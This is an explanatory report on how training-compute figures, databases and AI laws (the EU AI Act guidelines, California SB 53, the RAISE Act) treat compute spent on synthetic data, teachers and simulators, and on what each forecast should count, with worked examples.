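# Whether to count synthetic-data, simulation and world-model compute in AI capability forecasts

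## What a training-compute figure measures and what it can leave out

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Chip makers rate their hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed rather than a total. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

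Computers now generate much of the data that models learn from. For example, language models rewrite web pages to train other language models, and robots are trained in simulated rooms. Producing this data takes compute that most published training-compute figures omit. The omission matters to anyone who uses those figures to forecast AI capabilities.

Forecasters like training compute partly because they can see some of it coming. A developer has to reserve chips and settle the size of the model before a big run begins, and Erben and colleagues reckon that it typically knows one to three weeks beforehand whether the run will pass a given number of FLOP. The figure also tracks cost, since more operations need more chip time, so a forecaster can ask who could pay for a run ten times larger, and when. None of this would help much if compute had nothing to do with performance. The evidence that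 it does comes from scaling laws, which are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one), N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants to fit. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use a version with one more exponent. Loss falls as N and D grow, and N times D is, up to a constant, the training compute. D is a plain count of tokens, though, whoever or whatever wrote them. Better or worse data can only show up in the fitted constants.

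Training compute is less closely linked to other measures of performance than it is to loss. Erben and colleagues judge that it gives a usable, if weak, prediction of average performance over many tasks and a poor one for any single task. Comparing whole models by training compute can also mislead. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet beat it on many useful tasks. Epoch attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into post-training, the stage that follows the long first phase of learning to predict text. But the comparison covers only each model's final training run. GPT-5 likely used more compute than GPT-4.5 once the experiments leading up to those runs are included.

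### Two ways to estimate it

Developers seldom publish the number, so outsiders work it out. One method counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Hugging Face's small language model SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens (*SmolLM2*, 2025). Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so the calculation should count only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) accordingly uses 13 billion for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total.

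*CWM* (2025) explains the 6 in an appendix. To process a token, a model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This is the forward pass, the only pass needed when someone uses the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each weight and with each input. The preceding layer needs the result for the inputs to do its own calculations. Each of these two calculations is about as large as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and the total is 6. Generating a token therefore takes about a third as much arithmetic per parameter as training on one.

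The rule dates back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It ignores most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text, and that compute grows with the length of the text. The omission hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two differ by about 6%.

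The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, typically 30–50% in large training runs according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how its database fills gaps. The guide uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose developer reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the V100's peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

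Where both methods are possible, they agree fairly well: Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. An estimate from parameters and tokens covers only the model whose figures are entered. A hardware-based estimate covers everything that ran on the chips counted, so it includes data generation if the same cluster did that work during the same period, and the estimator cannot separate it from training afterwards. If a developer paid to generate data with another company's model over the internet, both methods miss the compute used to generate it.

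### One pipeline, three costs

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, ran an experiment small enough that its compute can be added up by hand. In one version, a teacher model, SmolLM2, rewrote web pages, each as a table followed by a question and answer about the table. The researchers then trained a student model with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch on about 21 billion tokens, half of them the teacher's text and half original web text. The student averaged 17.18 across 12 benchmarks. A student of the same size and design trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text, averaged 13.77.

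Both students took the same amount of direct training compute, the operations that go into running and updating the final model during training. Each used 6 × (1.2 × 10⁹) × (21 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

They differ in how much compute it took to produce them. The teacher, SmolLM2, wrote roughly 10.5 billion tokens at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, which makes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of generation compute. That is a minimum, because the teacher also had to read every page before rewriting it. If the pages were about as long as the tables, the figure doubles. Hugging Face had earlier used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train the teacher, which this report calls generator training compute.

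| What the figure includes | Student with rewritten text | Student with web text only |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The right-hand column never moves because people wrote the web text. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call human-generated data "expensive but computationally free". (Nearly free, anyway. Developers run classifiers over web text to pick out the good pages. The original text here came from FineWeb, a large web collection, and only from pages that scored 4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the classifier behind those scores relied on a language model with 70 billion parameters. The table leaves this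 out.)

In the left-hand column, the second row adds about a quarter to the total and the third multiplies it by more than 700. Attributing all of SmolLM2's training compute to the student is hard to justify, because Hugging Face had already trained the model for general use and would have used the same FLOP if nobody had made it a teacher. But an untrained teacher would have written gibberish, so counting none of its training compute also seems wrong.

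The proportions vary widely between projects. *SYNTH* (2025) describes two small models trained entirely on synthetic text. Their final runs took less than 1,000 H100-hours, while the whole project, including generation and experiments, took 20,000. Niklaus and colleagues put generation at about 4,000 hours. A useful summary is the generation ratio, which is the sum of generation compute and any simulation compute, divided by direct training compute. It is about 0.24 for the student in the table and, if chip-hours can stand in for FLOP, above 4 for SYNTH.

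In the older form of distillation, the student reads ordinary text rather than text written by the teacher, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) lists Google's Gemma 3 1B, which was trained this way on 2 trillion tokens, at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, in the same column as models trained without a teacher. The paper warns that its estimates exclude the compute used to generate data. It names the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the teacher. If that is correct, one forward pass of the teacher over those tokens would take 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the listed figure. Training the teacher on its own 14 trillion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

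Busbridge and colleagues write the three costs as a single sum. With the 2-and-6 approximation (they use a finer one) it reads

total ≈ 6·N_S·D_S + a·2·N_T·D_S + b·6·N_T·D_T

where S marks the student and T the teacher. The factors a and b run from 0 to 1 and set how much of the teacher's running and training to charge. The choice changes which method looks better. With b at 1, the best student that distillation can produce is always worse than a model of the same size that spent the whole budget on learning directly from text. If the teacher already exists and b is 0, distillation comes out ahead, up to a budget that grows with the size of the student. Nothing about the student itself has changed between the two cases.

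### Simulators, world models and the accounting boundary

Robots and game-playing programs learn largely from attempts at a task. The model that chooses the actions is the policy, and one recorded attempt is a rollout. A simulator runs these attempts in software. It is a hand-written program in which physics code computes how objects move and graphics code may draw what a camera would see. Nobody trains a simulator, so the generator training compute is zero, but running it uses simulation compute, and the policy also has to run forward passes to choose its actions. The 6 × parameters × tokens formula omits the simulation compute and counts the policy's forward passes only where they also serve as training steps. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, needed almost no compute to simulate the board. But Erben and colleagues estimate that its search took about 5.4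 × 10¹³ FLOP per move, compared with 10¹¹ to train on that move, so counting only the training steps would capture about 0.2% of the compute.

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene or environment will change, often in response to actions. NVIDIA's Cosmos models are a well-known example. A policy can be trained inside a world model, which generates what would happen after each action the policy outputs. This resembles training in a simulator, but the world model uses compute as a teacher model does, because it has to be trained and then needs further forward passes for every moment it generates. Developers sometimes build a policy from the world model's weights instead of training it on the world model's output. The world model is then a pretrained base, and the compute used to train it belongs in the policy's direct training compute.

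The same could have happened with the tables. If the researchers had started their student from SmolLM2's weights, the usual way of counting would have included all 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP of SmolLM2's training in the student's compute figure. Because they used only SmolLM2's text, the figure includes none of it. Settling such cases requires an accounting boundary, a rule for which operations a compute figure includes. Epoch AI's database and the EU's AI Act each have one.

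A forecaster can go wrong by counting too little compute or too much. If developers shift more and more of their work from training students to running teachers, direct training compute will barely change while the models improve, and a trend line fitted to it will attribute the gain to better algorithms. Pipeline compute, which counts everything, has the opposite problem. It places the student in the table level with SmolLM2, a larger model trained on about 500 times as many tokens, so anyone using it to predict the student's abilities would greatly overestimate them. In its piece on GPT-5, Epoch AI asked whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote its data, and left the question open. Forecasters also have to decide whether to count the compute used to run the teacher, and to train and run the simulator and the world model.

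## What existing databases and laws count

Researchers who compare many models often take their compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute with equal weight and excludes other uses of compute, such as generating synthetic data. It described this rule in a footnote to an October 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind. Under this rule, the two students in the experiment with rewritten web pages have the same compute total.

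In its guide to the database, Epoch AI counts the compute used to train any pretrained model that became a component of the new one. Fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. This seems slightly inconsistent with the footnote, which adds post-training to the total, so anyone who combines columns should check that each stage is counted exactly once. The guide has no rule for simulators or failed runs.

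The database has other errors besides the missing generation compute, and many are larger. Epoch AI grades each record by its 90% confidence interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". Omitting generation compute would make a figure three times too low only if generation took twice as much compute as direct training. The ratio was far lower than that for the student model trained on rewritten pages, and well above it for SYNTH. But a wrong guess about chip utilisation can be too high or too low, so such errors partly cancel over hundreds of models, while omitting generation can only make a figure too low. If the ratio of generation to training compute rises from year to year, the shortfall grows and the trend line is too flat.

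Some figures in the database may accidentally include the effect of generated data. When a developer publishes neither its hardware nor its token count, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models for which it knows both. This method will overestimate the compute used to train a small model that scores well because a strong teacher model wrote its training data. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, and a field in each record shows which method produced the figure, so forecasters can filter them out.

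### The EU counts generation, with exceptions

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which compute is counted can affect a company's legal obligations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is among the most capable models, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company that puts such a model on the market must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The company can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

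Recital 111 of the EU AI Act describes what counts toward a model's total compute. Recitals are explanatory passages at the head of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties themselves. Under this recital, cumulative compute covers the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Compute used to generate synthetic data therefore counts, but the recital doesn't specify how much of it, or whether compute used to train the generator also counts.

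The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, gave providers more detail. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines gives "training compute" two meanings, each with its own threshold. For a model without systemic risk, it means the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider must use a broader, cumulative figure. The threshold for the narrower figure is 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model that can produce language, or images or video from text, is general-purpose.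 SmolLM2, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, would be just above this threshold. The Commission chose 10²³ after estimating the compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It calculated these estimates from parameters and tokens or from chip-hours, and did not add any compute for generating the data.

The general rule for the cumulative figure is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission says it cannot list every such activity, but it settles some cases.

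If a model is trained on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the forward passes used to generate it, including those for data it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, because it needed all of them to select the 10. Estimating generation compute from the number of synthetic tokens in the training set can therefore give too low a figure, which in this example would be a tenth of the correct one.

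Developers need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The Commission exempts it because such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the web. The exemption does not depend on who generated the data. On a plain reading, a developer could therefore exclude a teacher model's forward passes, which would otherwise count, by publishing the resulting text online.

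A provider also need not count compute that improved the model only through lessons that people learned from it. The Commission's example is failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. Under the rule on discarded samples, ninety rejected answers still count if they came from the batch that supplied the ten good ones, but none of the batch counts if all of it was a trial of a method that did not work.

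The annex also exempts the training of a parent model, its term for the teacher in distillation, and of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. It has no separate entry for the teacher's forward passes, but the general rule would seem to cover them, since they contribute to the student's capabilities. For Gemma 3 1B, that would mean adding the compute for running its teacher but not for training it. If a developer builds a model from existing weights, by merging models or by starting from a trained one, the compute used to produce those weights counts.

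The annex does not mention simulators. The general rule is broad enough to include them, but the question would rarely come up, because a robot policy that outputs only motor commands does not meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. A world model that generates video from text might meet that test.

Providers may use either of the usual estimation methods. They must record their assumptions, and their estimate must be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission introduced this margin partly because providers often have to estimate before a run has finished.

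The EU has since amended the AI Act, but none of the reported changes appears to affect how providers count FLOP. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems and leaves the core requirements alone, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) also lists new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools.

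The European Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. A July 2026 update from a law firm, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 2026, giving 28 April in one place and 18 July in another. That would mean a new edition, but given the Commission's date and the update's description of the same 10²³ test, an error in the year seems more likely. The threshold may still change, since an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

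### The Joint Research Centre study leaves generated text out

The study that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025 comes to nearly the opposite view of synthetic data. (It is outside advice and does not represent the Commission's position.) Erben and colleagues propose to count whatever contributes directly to parameter updates in the final model, and offer two questions for doubtful cases:

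1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs made for this particular model, which depend on the model's current state?

Computation counts toward the total if it passes either test. Ordinary training passes the first. Self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, passes the second because the games depend on how well the program plays at that moment. Text generation by a teacher model passes neither, because the text does not update anything by itself and a developer can store it, sell it or train other models on it. Erben and colleagues therefore treat generating the text like preparing any other dataset, and exclude the teacher's forward passes and training.

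The study does count the teacher's forward passes in the older form of distillation, where the student matches the teacher's probabilities. (The study mentions "logits", the raw scores from which a model calculates those probabilities.) The reason it gives is that these signals are tailored to the model being trained, or inseparable from its training, and so are of little use elsewhere.

That reason fits some kinds of distillation better than others. When the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token of it, the scores depend on the student's current state. But when teacher and student both read a fixed collection of web pages, the teacher's probabilities are the same whatever the student has learned. A developer could calculate them once, save them, and use them for every student that splits text into the same tokens. Under the second question, they should then be excluded,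 but Erben and colleagues include distillation from a teacher's probabilities without separating the two cases. In their annex, they describe distillation as an unsolved accounting problem.

They test the questions on a real model, Tülu 405B from AllenAI, a US research institute. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer better answers. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts from outside models and from the model as it stood before this stage. Another model graded the answers, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. Training then made the better answers more probable, measured against the probabilities that a frozen copy of the starting model gave the same answers.

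Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate the prompts, answers and grades, because other developers could reuse them. They count the training itself, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. They also count the frozen copy's forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because its probabilities are useless for training any other model. With 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the total for this stage is 8 × (1.5 × 10⁸) × (4.05 × 10¹¹), or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is about 0.001% of the model's total of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

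The model's own answers are harder to classify than this suggests. They depended on its state at the time, much as self-play games do, yet Erben and colleagues group them with the reusable data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes fresh answers after every few updates, and those would surely count under the second question. Erben and colleagues don't say where to draw the line between a single batch of answers and a constantly refreshed supply.

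Under the proposal, a provider could leave operations out of its detailed records if together they made up less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. The 20% is based on measurement error. Erben and colleagues would have providers report estimates from both parameters and hardware and take the geometric mean. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which puts the mean about 18% from each, and Erben and colleagues rounded this up to 20%. (The annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which changes the result by only about 1% at that gap.) They argue that uncounted compute of less than a fifth of the total would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, especially since thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart.

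Like the Commission, Erben and colleagues exclude abandoned experiments, which they regard as contributing to the field in general. But they disagree with the guidelines about samples that a developer generates and rejects. They doubt that anyone could set a consistent amount of compute per training example, because one developer may keep one answer in ten while another keeps one in a hundred.

The study recommends that providers leave synthetic data generation out of their training compute, but acknowledges that this conflicts with the law. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the methods that improve a model, "which should therefore count towards cumulative training compute". The guidelines follow the recital in counting the generation of private synthetic data, but agree with the study about public data and the training of teacher models.

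### Industry guidance and American law

AI companies have published their own rule through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with safety standards. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute does not mention synthetic data, teachers or simulators. Under the brief, developers should leave out discarded versions and branches, since the final model does not explicitly include information from them. They should also leave out recomputation, in which a chip calculates intermediate results a second time to avoid storing them, because this uses chip time without adding to the model's abilities. The European Commission also excludes recomputation.

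The brief also covers models with several parts. If developers combine independently trained models and then train the result further, all the compute counts toward one model. A chat model and a separate safety filter that work together still count separately if nobody has trained them together. In robotics, the rule would count the compute for a world model that developers built into a policy and trained with it, but it would not settle how to treat a world model that only supplied the policy's experience. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. This allowance is meant for small parts of the arithmetic inside a network, such as adding bias terms, so it is narrower than the 20% allowance in the Joint Research Centre study.

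In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI interprets the order as counting the sum of pre-training and post-training compute, but not synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues mention that the order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. This second threshold applied to the speed of the hardware, regardless of whether the chips were training a model or generating data for one.

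California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an earlier foundation model. A company that builds on someone else's model therefore has to add the compute used to train the original. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or simulation. A regulator could argue that the compute used for them should count, because the law doesn't say its list is complete, but the wording doesn't require it.

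New York's RAISE Act began with a similar threshold and a special rule for distillation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. A distilled model could therefore be covered because of its teacher, even if its own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the teacher's FLOP didn't have to be added to its total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that moved it towards California's approach, so the distillation rule may differ in the amended text.

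### One model under each rule

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of direct compute to train a language model and another 3 × 10²⁴ on generation, a generation ratio of 0.375. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, and considers that an extreme case. The company's model is under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if only direct compute counts, but over it, at 1.1 × 10²⁵, if all the generation counts too. Which figure applies depends on what the company generated and how it used the results.

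| Use of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training text that stays private | **1.1 × 10²⁵** | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing training text that is publicly accessible | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Calculating a teacher's probabilities for the student to match | **1.1 × 10²⁵** (under the general rule) | **1.1 × 10²⁵** | 8 × 10²⁴ |
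| Half on private training text, half on failed experiments | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The figures in bold exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. A plain reading of the Frontier Model Forum's brief gives 8 × 10²⁴ in every row, because the brief has no provision for adding generation compute. All the totals would be the same whether training the teacher took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

Erben and colleagues count the generation in the third row. It is three parts in eleven, or 27%, which is above the 20% limit, so the company would have to keep detailed records of it.

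The Commission's 30% margin also would not excuse a company in the first row that reported only its direct compute. The margin would be 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is 30% of the reported figure, but the missing generation compute is 3 × 10²⁴. An honest estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ for the total would be acceptable, however, because the true total lies within 30% of it. The company could therefore report a total below the threshold in good faith for a model that was above it.

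The choice of boundary can also decide who is responsible for a modified model. According to the European Commission, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one-third of the original's training compute. Suppose another company fine-tunes the invented model from the first row, using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of direct compute and 2 × 10²⁴ of private generation. The modification is 25% of the original on direct compute alone, and 36% (4 out of 11) with generation included on both sides. The cumulative definition should apply because the original is above 10²⁵, so the second company would become a provider.

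None of the American thresholds is relevant at this scale. For a model ten times as large, with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of direct compute and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of generation, the same discrepancy arises at the 10²⁶ threshold. The model would fall below it under a plain reading of California's definition and under Epoch AI's reading of Executive Order 14110, but above it if the generation compute were included.

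The table below shows how each source treats the main items. "Silent" means the text does not address the item, which is different from excluding it. The row for the Commission's guidelines applies to the 10²⁵ threshold.

| Source | Generation | Generator training | Simulation | Pretrained base model | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | No | No, by implication | Silent | Yes | Silent |
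| AI Act, Recital 111 | Yes | Silent | Silent | Yes, as pre-training | Silent |
| European Commission guidelines | Yes if private, including discarded samples; no if public | No for distillation teachers and reward models; otherwise silent | Silent, but the general rule may cover it | Yes | No |
| Erben and colleagues | No for reusable text; yes for teacher probabilities and self-play | No for models that write reusable data | Silent on physics simulators; the second question would cover rollouts by the current policy | Yes, but only the largest when a developer combines several | No |
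| Frontier Model Forum | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes, if developers train the combined model further | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No, on Epoch AI's reading | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| California SB 53 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Silent | Silent, but with a separate test for distilled models | Silent | Silent | Silent |

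## Choosing what to count for a given forecast

The European Commission's guidelines and Epoch AI's database each define which compute counts, and a forecast about either should use its definition. Other forecasts need different definitions, because the compute that makes a model capable differs from the compute its developer pays for, and an imitator may have to pay for much less than either. The table shows which compute each of four common forecasts should include.

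| Forecast | Compute to include |
|---|---|
| When models will pass a published threshold, or how many a database will list above it | Whatever the law or database counts |
| Who can afford to build a new frontier model | All compute for research and development, priced in dollars |
| How cheaply a follower can copy a model | Whatever the follower still has to pay for |
| How capable future models will be, judging by a compute trend | Direct training compute plus generation and simulation, unless the generation ratio is steady |

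### Predicting a published figure

To forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold, the forecaster has to predict what a curator or a regulator will record. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection covers models that would enter Epoch's database of notable models, and it counts training runs rather than products. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 more post-training.

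Such rules can matter as much as the FLOP count. When Epoch AI made the projection, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. Someone who predicted the number of entries without checking the definition of "notable" could be wrong by a factor of two.

The generation ratio, r, is useful even when the source doesn't count generation compute. Forecasters often use a company's chips to estimate how much compute it could put into its next model. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the company uses as much compute to generate data as to train on it, so r is 1. Direct training compute is then 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's database would list the model below 10²⁶. The company would need more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the whole pipeline for the model to be listed above 10²⁶.

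In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so it doubles about every five and a half months. If r is 1, a forecaster who forgot to divide by 1 + r would expect the crossing one doubling time too early. The undivided figure would be correct for the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, which counts private generation.

### Who can afford to build a model

A company building a frontier model pays for much more than the final training run, including smaller-scale experiments, data generation and training models it never releases. Research and development (R&D) compute covers all of this and is the widest boundary in common use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared R&D compute spending with the cost of final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies disclosed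 their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

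The shares are rough, partly because OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents it showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. According to Epoch AI, those reports gave $3 billion for training and a further $1 billion for research compute whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. It left out the $1.8 billion OpenAI spent running models for users.

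The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

On H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Across the ranges that Denain and Wu used for pre-training (15–35% utilisation and $1.50–$3 an hour), the cost is between about $12 million and $56 million. Erben and colleagues cite $7 million for the same amount of compute. But if the final run is a tenth of R&D spending, as at OpenAI, leaving out the rest causes a larger error than any of these assumptions.

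One family of models can greatly change a small company's share. Excluding MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers the median estimate for MiniMax from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The lower figure is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed the video models' final runs but could not remove the research behind them. Z.ai's spending figure covers only compute bought from other companies, so it omits any research Z.ai did on its own hardware.

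These figures are all shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 18% of the FLOP.

The choice of boundary can reverse a trend. Although GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The smaller final run therefore did not mean that frontier models were becoming affordable for poorer companies.

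R&D compute is too broad a measure for predicting what a particular model can do. A year's spending supports many models, including some that fail, and the published totals don't show how much of it went to generating data.

### What a copy costs

A forecast for a follower counts its own training runs, any data it has to generate or buy, and the experiments it cannot avoid. It leaves out the teacher's training, because someone else has already done it. In the sum that Busbridge and colleagues use for distillation, this means setting b, the share of the teacher's training to count, to zero.

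Generated data can be cheap. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, gives the cost of an existing method called SWE-smith, which plants a bug in working software, has a strong teacher model fix it, and records the attempt. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the teacher, each recorded attempt costs about $0.52, so 20,000 would cost about $10,000. If somebody has published a suitable dataset, the follower pays nothing for generation. Some followers may also take data without permission. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on.

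Published figures for training a student model can leave out compute that some developers would need. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) compares several ways to train a student on its own answers while a teacher corrects them. Its method, Prep-OPD, first trains the teacher to continue from the student's unfinished answers. Training the student to the selected checkpoint then took 16.4 GPU-hours, compared with 36.9 for a rival method, FastOPD. Neither figure includes preparing the teachers. A developer who already has the prepared teacher can use 16.4 GPU-hours as a forecast, but anyone else would have to add the compute for preparing it.

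Followers can skip experiments that others have already done, so they might put more of their R&D budget into final runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to tell.

A follower's costs also don't show what it would take to get ahead. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in December 2025, separates two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Distillation and synthetic data may speed up catch-up in particular, because a model that already has the capability can write training data for smaller ones. However, *SERA* notes that a student model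 can seldom go much beyond its teacher.

A forecast of when cheap copies will appear therefore has to estimate when someone will first build a good enough teacher, which depends on R&D budgets at the frontier, and how long it will then take a follower to get access to the teacher's output and train on it. The low cost of a copy matters only for that delay.

### Extrapolating capability from a compute trend

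Forecasters who extrapolate capability usually plot models' scores against their training compute and extend the line. If D is direct training compute, then

total compute = D × (1 + r)

This total leaves out generator training, which would bring in the problem of dividing a shared teacher's cost. Between two dates,

growth in total = growth in D × (1 + r at the end) ÷ (1 + r at the start)

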